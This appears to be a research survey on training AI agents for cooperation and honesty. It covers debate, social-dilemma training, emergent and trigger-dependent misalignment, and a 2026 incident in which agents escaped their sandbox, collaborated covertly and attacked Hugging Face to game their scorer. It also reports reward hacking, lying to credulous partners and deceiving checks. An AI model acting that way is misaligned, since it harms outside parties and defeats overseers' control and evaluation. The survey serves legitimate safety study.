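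Researchers have since trained models to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training debaters through self-play made judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also supports using debate when the judge is less capable than the model it is scoring. Developers will face this situation if AI systems come to know more than the people supervising them.

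The 2026 results on cheating are more informative about honesty. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarizes work by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters using reinforcement learning with a weaker language model as the judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares debate training with standard reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI model scores the answers without a debate. Debate training reduced reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

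These findings are compatible. A rival that points out tricks can make them less effective without making them useless, so debate may improve on an unassisted judge and still leave a good deal of cheating. Debate should help least with errors that both debaters know the judge will make, because an accurate objection won't change the verdict.

People may be better judges of debates than weak AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that human judges corrected their mistakes after a debate and weaker AI models did not. This result is encouraging for debate with human judges, as Irving and colleagues first described it, but less so for the way developers would probably use debate in training. Training would require an enormous number of verdicts, and human time is expensive. Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict what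 human judges would decide and letting it judge most of the debates. Debaters would then have an incentive to exploit whatever the model had failed to learn about people.

Using several different judges could make it harder for debaters to exploit a judge's mistakes, since the judges might not all make the same ones. The UK AI Security Institute proposed this in 2025, and the study of human and AI judges tested panels that varied in size, diversity and the rule for combining votes. The study still describes preventing debaters from exploiting the judge as an open problem.

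### After the debate is over

As with intrinsic and instrumental obedience, training in front of a sufficiently good judge can't distinguish a debater that cares about the truth from one that cares only about winning. Some versions of debate also assign each side an answer to defend. A model that practices both roles learns to defend false answers as well as true ones, even if it loses more often when defending the false ones.

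The difference would matter after training. Irving and colleagues pointed out that developers don't need to run the debate when people are using the system, because it can just give its opening answer, but then no rival is there to object. A model might keep telling the truth out of habit, as the robots would among strangers. One that knew nobody would challenge it could instead behave like the tuned Diplomacy agent. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* leaves the effects on deception, scheming and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) to future work, along with tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Better scores from a judge are therefore weak evidence about what a model would say when no one was checking.

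Developers could maintain the incentive to be honest in deployment by sending a random share of the model's real answers to a debate. Suppose a lie gains 1 point if nobody challenges it and loses 10 if a rival exposes it, and that rivals expose every lie they examine. Lying then lowers the model's expected score if rivals examine more than one answer in 11. This might be a useful safeguard even if the model has no preference for truth. It would not deter a lie that left nobody able to impose the penalty.

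## Training language models on social dilemmas

Baker's agents had no prior knowledge when training began, so everything they learned about cooperation came from the training environment. A language model is trained on a huge amount of human writing about promises, fairness and revenge before it is trained on a game, so social pressure has to act on habits the model already has.

Earlier language models were fairly cooperative. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Fontana and colleagues in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 each played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated at least as much as a typical person. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports a 48-fold difference in cooperation rates among more recent models, with the human average of about 37% near the middle of the range. Which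 company trained a model explained more of this variation than the model's size or reasoning ability did. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games, where everyone gains if all contribute to a shared pot but each player earns more by holding back.

A developer who wants a more cooperative model can change the game, the learning rule or the reward. Ngo's structural modifications change only the game. Most attempts to train language models to cooperate have changed the learning rule or the reward, so their results are only indirect evidence about his idea.

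### Splitting ten coins

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models on three two-player games of ten rounds each. One was the prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models couldn't simply draw on pretraining text about it. In another, the players divided hats, books and balls without talking, and both were shown each item's value to each player.

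The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. In every round, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each of ten coins is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players send one message each and then simultaneously claim a number of coins. If the claims add up to ten or less, both players get what they claimed. Otherwise, the coins are split in proportion to the claims. The players then see both hands and both claims, so each can tell whether the other lied.

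The pair does best if both tell the truth and the player with the winning hand takes every coin. That player earns 100 points and the other earns nothing, so both average 50 because each is equally likely to win. But the player with the losing hand can also claim all ten coins. Each player then gets five, which gains the losing hand's player 5 points and loses the partner 50. If both players always claim everything, they average (50 + 5) / 2 = 27.5.

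### Greed from ordinary training

Piche and colleagues began with a standard RL method, in which a model played against itself and each player was rewarded for its own points. Models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all learned to play greedily in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models at first earned more than mutual defection would give them, then drifted down to that level. In the other games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before collapsing, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and became greedy without first cooperating.

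In Trust-and-Split, the trained models reported their hands truthfully to each other, and then each claimed all the coins. Lying would presumably have gained them nothing, because their partner would have claimed everything anyway.

Lying became worthwhile when the partner was more trusting. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort and not trained during the experiment. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to gain at the large one's expense. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the large model accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result after about 150 steps. The reward contained nothing about lying, so the incentive to lie came from the partner's credulity. Social pressure worked much as the 2020 proposals expected,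 but it produced an unwanted trait.

### Learning with the other learner in mind

Ordinary RL does not account for how an agent's partner also learns from the agent's moves. To address this, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks.

The method assumes that players tend to repeat moves that work out well for them. Alice can therefore encourage Bob to repeat a move that helps her by making sure he does well afterward, and discourage a move that hurts her by making sure he does badly.

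To measure how well a move worked out, the training program compares several games that have the same random hands. A player's advantage in a round is the number of points it earns from then on, minus the average in the comparison games. Let *A*ₜ be Alice's advantage in round *t* and *B*ₜ be Bob's. Ordinary RL strengthens Alice's move in proportion to *A*ₜ, while Advantage Alignment uses

*A*ₜ + *β* × *γ* × *B*ₜ × (*γ* *A*ₜ₋₁ + *γ*² *A*ₜ₋₂ + …).

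The sum in brackets measures how well Alice has done so far. Recent rounds get more weight because *γ* is slightly below 1, and *β* sets the strength of the extra term.

Suppose *β* is 0.5, *γ* is 0.9, and Alice cooperates in round 2, which gives her an advantage of −1 and Bob an advantage of 3. Ordinary RL would make her less likely to cooperate. But if Bob cooperated in round 1 and gave Alice an advantage of 3, the extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 3), or about 3.6. The total is then 2.6, so training makes her more likely to cooperate after he has cooperated. If he instead defected in round 1 and gave her an advantage of −3, the total is −4.6, so training makes her less likely to cooperate after a defection. Over many games, she learns something close to tit-for-tat.

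If *β* is too large, the method can backfire. Two negative advantages multiply to give a positive number, so agents can increase the extra term by doing badly themselves. Piche and colleagues therefore used the smallest *β* that reliably prevented greedy play. They also gave each agent a 50% chance of facing an earlier version of itself. The method needs both players' rewards during training, which are easy to get in a simulation, but the trained model plays without them.

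The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split for versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Piche and colleagues trained each version eight times.

| Pair of players | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Both trained on their own points | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both trained on the pair's total points | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Total points against own points | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Both trained with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
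| Advantage Alignment against own points | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment against total points | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Models trained on the pair's total reward cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but greedy players could easily exploit them, as in Melting Pot. Models trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated less with each other but lost much less to greedy players.

The models also took advantage of players that were too generous. In the game with hats, books and balls, they earned 134 against programs that always cooperated, while those programs earned 102.7. With copies of themselves, the models averaged 109.8, about 86% of the maximum. They had learned to cooperate with partners that might retaliate and, to some extent, to exploit those that wouldn't. Someone who trusted such a model completely might therefore get a worse deal than someone who monitored it.

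In a harder test, Piche and colleagues froze the models trained with Advantage Alignment and used ordinary RL to train new opponents against them. The opponents learned to cooperate, even though they had a strong incentive to find a weakness, as the small model had done with GPT-OSS-120B. This is good evidence that one reciprocating model can change what its partners learn.

The training was less dependable. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Every run also ended in greedy play when they removed the extra term but kept the earlier versions as opponents.

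### Varied partners and ordinary learning

Playing against earlier versions of a single model may not give an agent enough variety to learn reciprocity. When Weis and colleagues trained agents on the prisoner's dilemma, half the games were against other learning agents and half were against simple programs. Each program had its own randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round.

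With this mixture, the learning agents ended up cooperating with each other, even under a standard RL algorithm. They ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues either removed the simple programs or told the agents at the start who they were facing, instead of leaving them to work it out.

This cooperation arises from agents trying to extort each other. An agent that adapts to its partner can be exploited, because the partner can make cooperating on unfair terms the agent's best response. Weis and colleagues froze an adaptable agent and trained a second agent against it, and the second agent learned to extort a larger share of the points. When they paired two agents that had learned extortion and continued training, each pushed the other toward cooperation.

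This is close to the pure form of the 2020 idea, because the designer changes the agents' partners and what the agents know about them, but not the reward. However, the agents were small models that had not been trained on human text. Large language models can also adapt during a conversation, but the experiment doesn't show whether varied partners would overcome the greed that Piche and colleagues observed.

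### Rules that make cooperation pay

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the rules of the games that full-sized language models played, but did not train the models. They told six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, to maximize their own points in four social dilemmas. In single rounds, the newer models nearly always defected. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

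Tewolde and colleagues then added one mechanism at a time:

- **Repetition:** players meet the same partner again and remember recent rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners but can see a partner's recent record. A fuller version also includes the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can let a third party choose for them. The mediator might, for example, cooperate only if everyone has handed over the decision.
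- **Contracts:** players agree to pay each other for particular actions.

The players themselves proposed mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. In the results below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average across all models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Fuller reputation | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not tested |
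| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to whichever models scored best. The more cooperative models died out when there was no mechanism, but the same competitive pressure led to almost complete cooperation under repetition, mediation or contracts. The simulation selected among finished models rather than training one, but the result is encouraging for designers who hope to change what competition favors. Tewolde and colleagues proved that each kind of mechanism can make cooperation stable under suitable conditions, but universal defection remains stable too, so the mechanisms don't guarantee cooperation.

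The cooperation was clearly instrumental. The models usually justified it by their own payoffs or by what rational players would do, and they defected when the mechanism was absent. This isn't surprising, since their instructions were to maximize their own points. Whether a model trained long under contracts would keep cooperating without them remains open. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) found that honesty also depended on the rules. Most models, including reliably honest ones, shifted toward making deals when they received a salary or toward deception when they were anonymous.

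### When longer memories reduce cooperation

More information made the reputation mechanism less effective, although in theory it should help players identify free-riders. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, worsens a related effect. They compared seven families of open models at three stages: after pretraining on text, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last 40.

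In the six games with two possible actions, seeing the longer history reduced cooperation by an average of about 1 percentage point in the pretrained models, 8 points after fine-tuning on examples, and 11 after the last stage. The additional 3 points could be due to chance, so most of the effect seems to come from the example answers rather than from RL. Liu and colleagues suggest that post-training may make models quicker to stop cooperating after a defection or slower to resume. Each time one player stops, the other then has a reason to stop too.

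The models also differed in how much they cooperated overall. In one game, each of three players could give up some of its own payoff to benefit the other two. With 40 rounds visible, the pretrained models gave about 54% of the time, compared with 14% after fine-tuning on examples and 10% after the last stage of training. The pretrained models' rate stayed between 53% and 54% however large the benefit was. A rate this steady and this close to 50% may partly reflect inattention to the payoffs rather than generosity.

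A one-round test can give the wrong impression of how a model behaves in repeated games. In a public goods game played once, models from the last training stage contributed 8.6 percentage points more than models fine-tuned only on examples. In the repeated game with the longer history, they contributed 0.8 points less. Later training can restore some cooperation. In one model family that Liu and colleagues followed through seven stages, training to follow instructions raised cooperation in both one-round and repeated games, although the longer history still reduced cooperation more than it had in the pretrained model.

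These models had ordinary assistant training, with no social dilemmas chosen to shape their motives. A developer who added such dilemmas would be working against whatever the model had learned about other players in the rest of post-training.

### Effort that nobody sees

Reciprocity and reputation work only if others can tell who cooperated. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies a game in which useful effort is hidden. Each agent chooses from several options with visible values, but one option is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can find out which one, and an agent that checks loses *k* points and gives up a local reward of 0.35. It can then post an anonymous warning. The team succeeds only if every agent chooses its best safe option.

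In one experiment, Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team would succeed if the tested model checked and fail if it didn't. Success was worth 1 point in total, and the model received a share *α* of it. Checking therefore paid only when

*α* > 0.35 + *k*.

If checking cost 0.1, for example, the model needed a share of more than 45%.

GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule closely. It never checked when its share was slightly too small and always checked when its share was slightly larger than necessary. Claude Opus 4.8 checked in 46% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, and Claude Fable 5 in 98%, although both understood the payoffs perfectly. Some of their explanations mentioned protecting the other agent.

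This looks like concern for a partner beyond self-interest, but Fable behaved very differently in the full game, where the partner was not scripted. It checked in 56% of episodes when *k* was 0 and in only 6% when *k* was 0.15, and its teams never succeeded. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have concluded either that Fable was unusually helpful or that it stopped helping as soon as *k* rose.

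Malenfant also tried GEPA, in which a model reviews its own attempts and rewrites its instructions to score higher. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, the team's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but the share of episodes with a check fell from 51% to 0.3%. In this version of the game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. The new instructions relied on that pattern, so the agents no longer needed to help each other. When Malenfant changed the pattern in two ways, the success rate fell to 12.5% and 0%.

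Ngo's planner and worker could fail in the same way if the worker learned to guess the task. Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, changes how the optimizer measures success. It compares pairs of games that look the same but have different hidden facts, and credits the checks that improved the outcome. The resulting instructions kept the agents checking under all three patterns, though the smaller models still often failed to use the warnings they received.

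### Unfamiliar partners and situations

A model that cooperates in training may still do badly with unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes a contest that applied Melting Pot's approach to language models. All 25 teams used Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. They wrote programs around it to manage its memory, calculations and prompts, but did not train it. Their agents haggled over prices, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, and negotiated an alliance between villages.

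The final test had 14 new scenarios with unfamiliar partners. Agents averaged 0.426 out of a best possible score of 1, and only five did significantly better than a simple baseline agent designed to act rationally. They had particular trouble with scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behavior. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, so people can overfit an agent's design without changing the model's weights. The contest used one fairly small model, so its scores are weak evidence of what current frontier models could do.

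Training can carry over to new games to some extent. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on three games in which some players hide their roles, including Werewolves. The reward depended mainly on which team won. The model's win rate rose from 57% to 81% in those games and from 40% to 54% in three similar games it had never played. The gain in the new games was fragile, as a repeat run reached 51% early on but fell to 38% with further training. In a wider set of 17 games, most of the improvement was in games with hidden roles, and performance did not change significantly in simple games where players choose their actions simultaneously.

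A model can learn to win more often without caring about its partners. *MARSHAL* (2025) found that playing strategic games against itself made a model better at reasoning with other agents, but this is weak evidence about whether it would treat them well.

Studies that train models on social dilemmas have mostly tested them on social dilemmas too. Piche and colleagues used the same three games for training and testing. *MoralReason* (2025) describes work by Tennant and colleagues, who changed the reward to reflect different moral theories. Their models applied what they had learned to other games, but *MoralReason* argues that those games were too similar to the training games to show general moral behavior.

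He and colleagues went further by also testing their models outside games, in conversations where an assistant has an incentive to conceal bad news, to see whether deception or restraint learned in play carries over. Cooperation needs a similar test. For example, two models could share a limited supply of computing time while working for different people. If a model trained with Advantage Alignment took only its fair share when its partner could not retaliate, that would be much better evidence of a cooperative motive than another good score in Trust-and-Split.

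## How traits learned in training spread in language models

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can change how it behaves in unrelated conversations. The 2020 proposals depended on a similar effect, since obedience or cooperation learned in a simulated world was supposed to carry over to real work. Most of the evidence from language models concerns bad traits, which stand out in a model that is normally helpful.

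### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. The resulting models wrote insecure code, and in conversations about other subjects they sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

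Training on secure answers to the same requests had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure answers when users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The code alone therefore can't explain the change. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant can write insecure code for a teacher without bad intentions, but is more likely to have them if it adds such code to someone's program unasked.

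According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists studies that reproduced it with other training data, including bad medical advice and examples of reward hacking, and in other kinds of models, including reasoning models.

### Misbehavior that depends on context

Developers don't normally fine-tune a model on bad examples alone. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites Minder and colleagues (2026), who argue that narrow data doesn't realistically represent full training and that researchers should mix in harmless data.

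In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and had other models judge the answers. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, less than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. But when they told the model to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate was still 22.3%, and for GPT-4.1 it was 31.2%.

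Subjects other than code can also trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes for other dishes. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when they said they were bored on a road trip.

Good training worked better when it came after the bad training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the Python format, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, still about ten times the rate without it. This gives some support to Ngo's hope that later training can remove a bad trait, but it also shows that a model can pass the usual tests while keeping a little of the trait.

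A trait can appear in tasks very different from the one that produced it and still depend on superficial features of the training. For example, an agent that learned obedience by doing chores for avatars in a simulated valley might obey any request that resembled those chores but ignore similar requests in an office. Testing it in more simulated valleys would not reveal the problem.

### Telling a model that cheating is allowed

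In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that emergent misalignment can also come from reward hacking in RL much like the training Anthropic uses for its own models. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the grading program removed it before scoring the answer. Models that learned to cheat on the tasks also became misaligned more broadly.

MacDiarmid and colleagues substantially reduced this spread by telling the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable. This technique, called inoculation prompting, changes only what a model is told about its situation, so it closely resembles the structural modifications that Ngo proposed. Their result is some of the best evidence that such a change can affect what a model learns from the same reward.

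Dubiński and colleagues found limits to this technique when they fine-tuned models on example answers. In one experiment, they paired every example of insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". (A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation.) Afterward, the model behaved much better in ordinary tests, but it became misaligned again under some harmless system prompts, including one that told it to be a truth-seeking AI. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

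Training on requests from teachers also produced some misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated that part of the 2025 study with GPT-4.1, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when they presented the questions as material for a class. For GPT-4o, that rate was only 0.3%.

Unlike the models in these experiments, Anthropic's models trained on their own answers, and the training data included their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences by training models on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. The system prompt told the model to answer trivia questions this way but to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. Under the same prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the eight unrelated questions 21.6% of the time after training on another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% of the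 time after training on its own. After training on its own answers, it gave no misaligned answers under a similar prompt or one with the opposite meaning. In separate tests, including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment.

Permission may therefore leave less hidden misalignment in Anthropic's models than the simplest experiments suggest. But training a Qwen model on its own answers did not help in a related test, and none of these experiments used RL. MacDiarmid and colleagues themselves found context-dependent misalignment in a model after further training on human feedback.

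### Choosing a character or building a drive

Pretraining on text by and about many kinds of people enables a model to write in the voice of any of them. One explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning selects among these characters, or personas, rather than creating a new motive.

Suppose a model initially treats a helpful assistant as 1,000 times as likely as a malicious one. A malicious assistant deliberately puts a security hole in half of its programs, while a helpful one does so by mistake in 1% of them. Each insecure example multiplies the odds of a malicious assistant, relative to a helpful one, by 50. After two examples, the malicious assistant is 2.5 times as likely as the helpful one. If a teacher had asked for the insecure code, both assistants would have written it, so the examples would leave the odds at 1,000 to one in favor of the helpful assistant.

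The same reasoning explains why mixed data can hide the problem. Ordinary helpful conversations are evidence against a character that is always malicious, but not against one that is malicious only when writing code. Weighing evidence this way is a useful approximation of what the account predicts, though fine-tuning doesn't literally calculate the odds.

Some of the evidence that learned traits spread comes from training data with nothing malicious in it. In one study, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. When later questions asked for the same format, the model acted like Hitler and became broadly misaligned. Nobody had trained it to express his views, so it must have drawn on what it already knew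 about him.

Researchers have also found features inside models that correspond to personas and help cause emergent misalignment. A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and remain helpful otherwise, but *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites Soligo and colleagues (2026) as showing that adopting a broad persona is the easier solution.

Alternatively, training might build a new drive. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a shortcut that works on one task could develop into a general habit of pursuing whatever an evaluator can be made to reward. This is closer to what Ngo expected of agents that gather resources throughout training. For example, an agent might first learn to exploit a bug in one test. After being rewarded for many different exploits, it might start every task by looking for a way around the test.

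These explanations predict different kinds of spread. A drive for reward should lead a model to cheat on new tasks, but it doesn't explain why the model would praise Nazis. The drive should also grow just as strongly when cheating is permitted, because the reward is the same. The idea that training selects a character therefore better explains emergent misalignment and the effect of permission. But both processes could occur over a long period of RL, which could first make a cheating character more likely and then strengthen its habits far beyond anything in the pretraining text.

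*Re-Emergent Misalignment* favors another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. Ordinary forgetting can't fully explain the misalignment, since training on secure code doesn't produce it. The misalignment also appears in helpful-only models, which developers train to answer requests without the usual refusals. These models have less safety training to lose, though they may still have learned some good behavior from it.

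If traits spread mostly because models adopt familiar characters, the results apply less directly to the agents Ngo had in mind. Those agents would have started without any human text, so they would have had no familiar characters to adopt. A few rewards for obedience could not have made them like the loyal assistants in human fiction. They would have had to learn each of that character's traits through experience, and they might have learned some without the others.

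### Obedience in current models

Developers now train nearly all their language models to follow instructions. They usually begin by fine-tuning a pretrained model on example requests and good answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict their preferences. Finally, RL trains the model to write answers that this network scores highly. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) warned in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that such training rewards a model for appearing harmless and ethical, which gives it an incentive to exploit its judges' mistakes. Developers have since added a lot of RL on tasks that a program can check, where a model can exploit the program's mistakes instead.

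Models also have to handle conflicting instructions. For example, a bank might want its assistant to discuss only banking, while a customer wants help with a poem. Developers generally train models to follow the developer's own rules first, then the system prompt of the company using the model, and then the user's requests. Models should treat text from a web page or an unknown program only as information, because otherwise anyone could take control of a model by publishing a command.

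This has much in common with Ngo's proposal to reward agents for obeying people. The agent earns a reward for carrying out requests, which come in ordinary language and cover a very wide range of tasks. Ranking the sources of instructions also addresses the worry that agents would exploit one another by imitating the voice that gives orders.

But current models don't have to give up food or fall behind rivals when they obey. Most requests in their training also don't conflict with any goal they are known to have. And developers train models to refuse harmful orders, such as burning down a granary, whereas Ngo wanted agents to practice obeying them.

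Instruction training also comes later, after most of a model's abilities have developed, when Ngo thought it would be too late. But predicting text does less to encourage resource-seeking than years of simulated competition would.

In an early case, OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, and the model's obedience spread further than intended. It gave competent answers to questions it wasn't supposed to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Ngo and colleagues report a conjecture by Shah and colleagues that this was goal misgeneralization, in which the reward was correct but the model learned to help with any request instead of only acceptable ones.

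More recent tests have found failures in the opposite direction. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in every training example. They trained ten models and excluded one in which this did not suppress the persona. The other nine rarely called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but did so almost every time when given the training prompt. They also did so fairly often when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters, because the wording had become a cue for the behavior. Results varied widely between training runs, and the problem was much smaller with a different training prompt, so this may not be a common failure.

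Khursheed and colleagues found, using written rules, that instructions are harder to follow when breaking them would raise the score. An accident at OpenAI was a much larger test of the same kind.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Thousands of agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Each was instructed to exploit a target program only through one particular flaw.

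Some agents found they could leave messages for each other in a shared internal service. They also found a way onto the internet and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of those 700 were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

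The incident seems to have begun with unsolvable tasks. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Unable to succeed honestly, the agents looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. They believed it would check whether they had used the intended flaw, but OpenAI had not included that check.

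The agents cooperated surprisingly well. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, passed on notes when they were running out of time, and accepted work from agents acting as coordinators. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but might help the others, though some of these agents reasoned that they had little to lose because they expected to fail anyway. METR saw few explicit trades and noticed no free-riding, whereas Baker's agents learned to reciprocate.

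The agents gave people much less consideration. They often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting people to what was happening, but none did.

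This resembles Hubinger's worry about agents that cooperate with each other but not with us. However, these agents were trying to get a high score on a test that people had given them, not pursuing a goal of their own against humanity. METR also found that they tried to deceive automated checks much more often than they tried to deceive people. Their behavior depended heavily on context, as it did for the models of Dubiński and colleagues. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the system prompt and surrounding software it uses in its products could reduce the frequency of attacks on outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

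The incident is also evidence about obedience. The messages came from agents with no authority to give orders, yet agents sometimes treated them as more important than OpenAI's instructions. When another agent asked one of them to sacrifice its own task, it reasoned, "We should obey collective." Obedience was not the usual reason for joining the attack, though. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave information about the scoring program or access to it as a reason, 25 mentioned an assignment or division of labor, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. (An agent could have several reasons.)

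In Ngo's proposed safety test, obeying unfamiliar AIs would count in an agent's favor. Here, a willingness to take orders from other AIs made the agents more dangerous. The test would be more useful if the other AIs sometimes gave orders that conflicted with a person's instructions.

The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They warned that it tended to adopt the agents' point of view, so its summaries may be too charitable. They also didn't have time to carefully check how it had classified the agents' reasons.

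### Whether multi-agent training was a cause

OpenAI trains its most advanced models to divide work among several agents, which communicate through an official collaboration tool. It believes the agents began using improvised channels because they generalized from this training, in which working with other agents is beneficial. It found rare cases in earlier training runs where agents had already communicated through such channels without the tool, and further training had reinforced the behavior. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of an unofficial message board more obvious to agents during the test.

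In one of those training runs, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI also found that cheating and attempts to break out of the intended environment became more common during training, and that some of these attempts earned a reward. The message board is therefore a plausible example of a trait spreading from multi-agent training, but the attack itself had several other likely causes, including rewards for cheating, impossible tasks and models that had learned to keep trying for a very long time.

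METR did not investigate how the behavior arose in training, which was outside the agreed scope. It mentions only that one researcher said agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed one another's requests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether such misbehavior can be traced to particular RL runs.

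In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, Anderson states that OpenAI believes its training of subagents played an important part in making agents defer to each other. OpenAI's own report makes a narrower claim about how the unofficial communication began, and Anderson acknowledges that some of his claims about the incident are somewhat speculative. He also notes that agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated without permission during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, and that it would help to know whether Anthropic trains subagents in a similar way. A better test would be to compare otherwise identical models trained with and without a collaboration tool.

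Anthropic has made a similar comparison for a different trait. Anderson describes how Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to help the models resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left both kinds of training out for Claude Opus 4.8, the behavior disappeared. This is more direct evidence that designers can change how a model treats other agents by changing its training environments, although it doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

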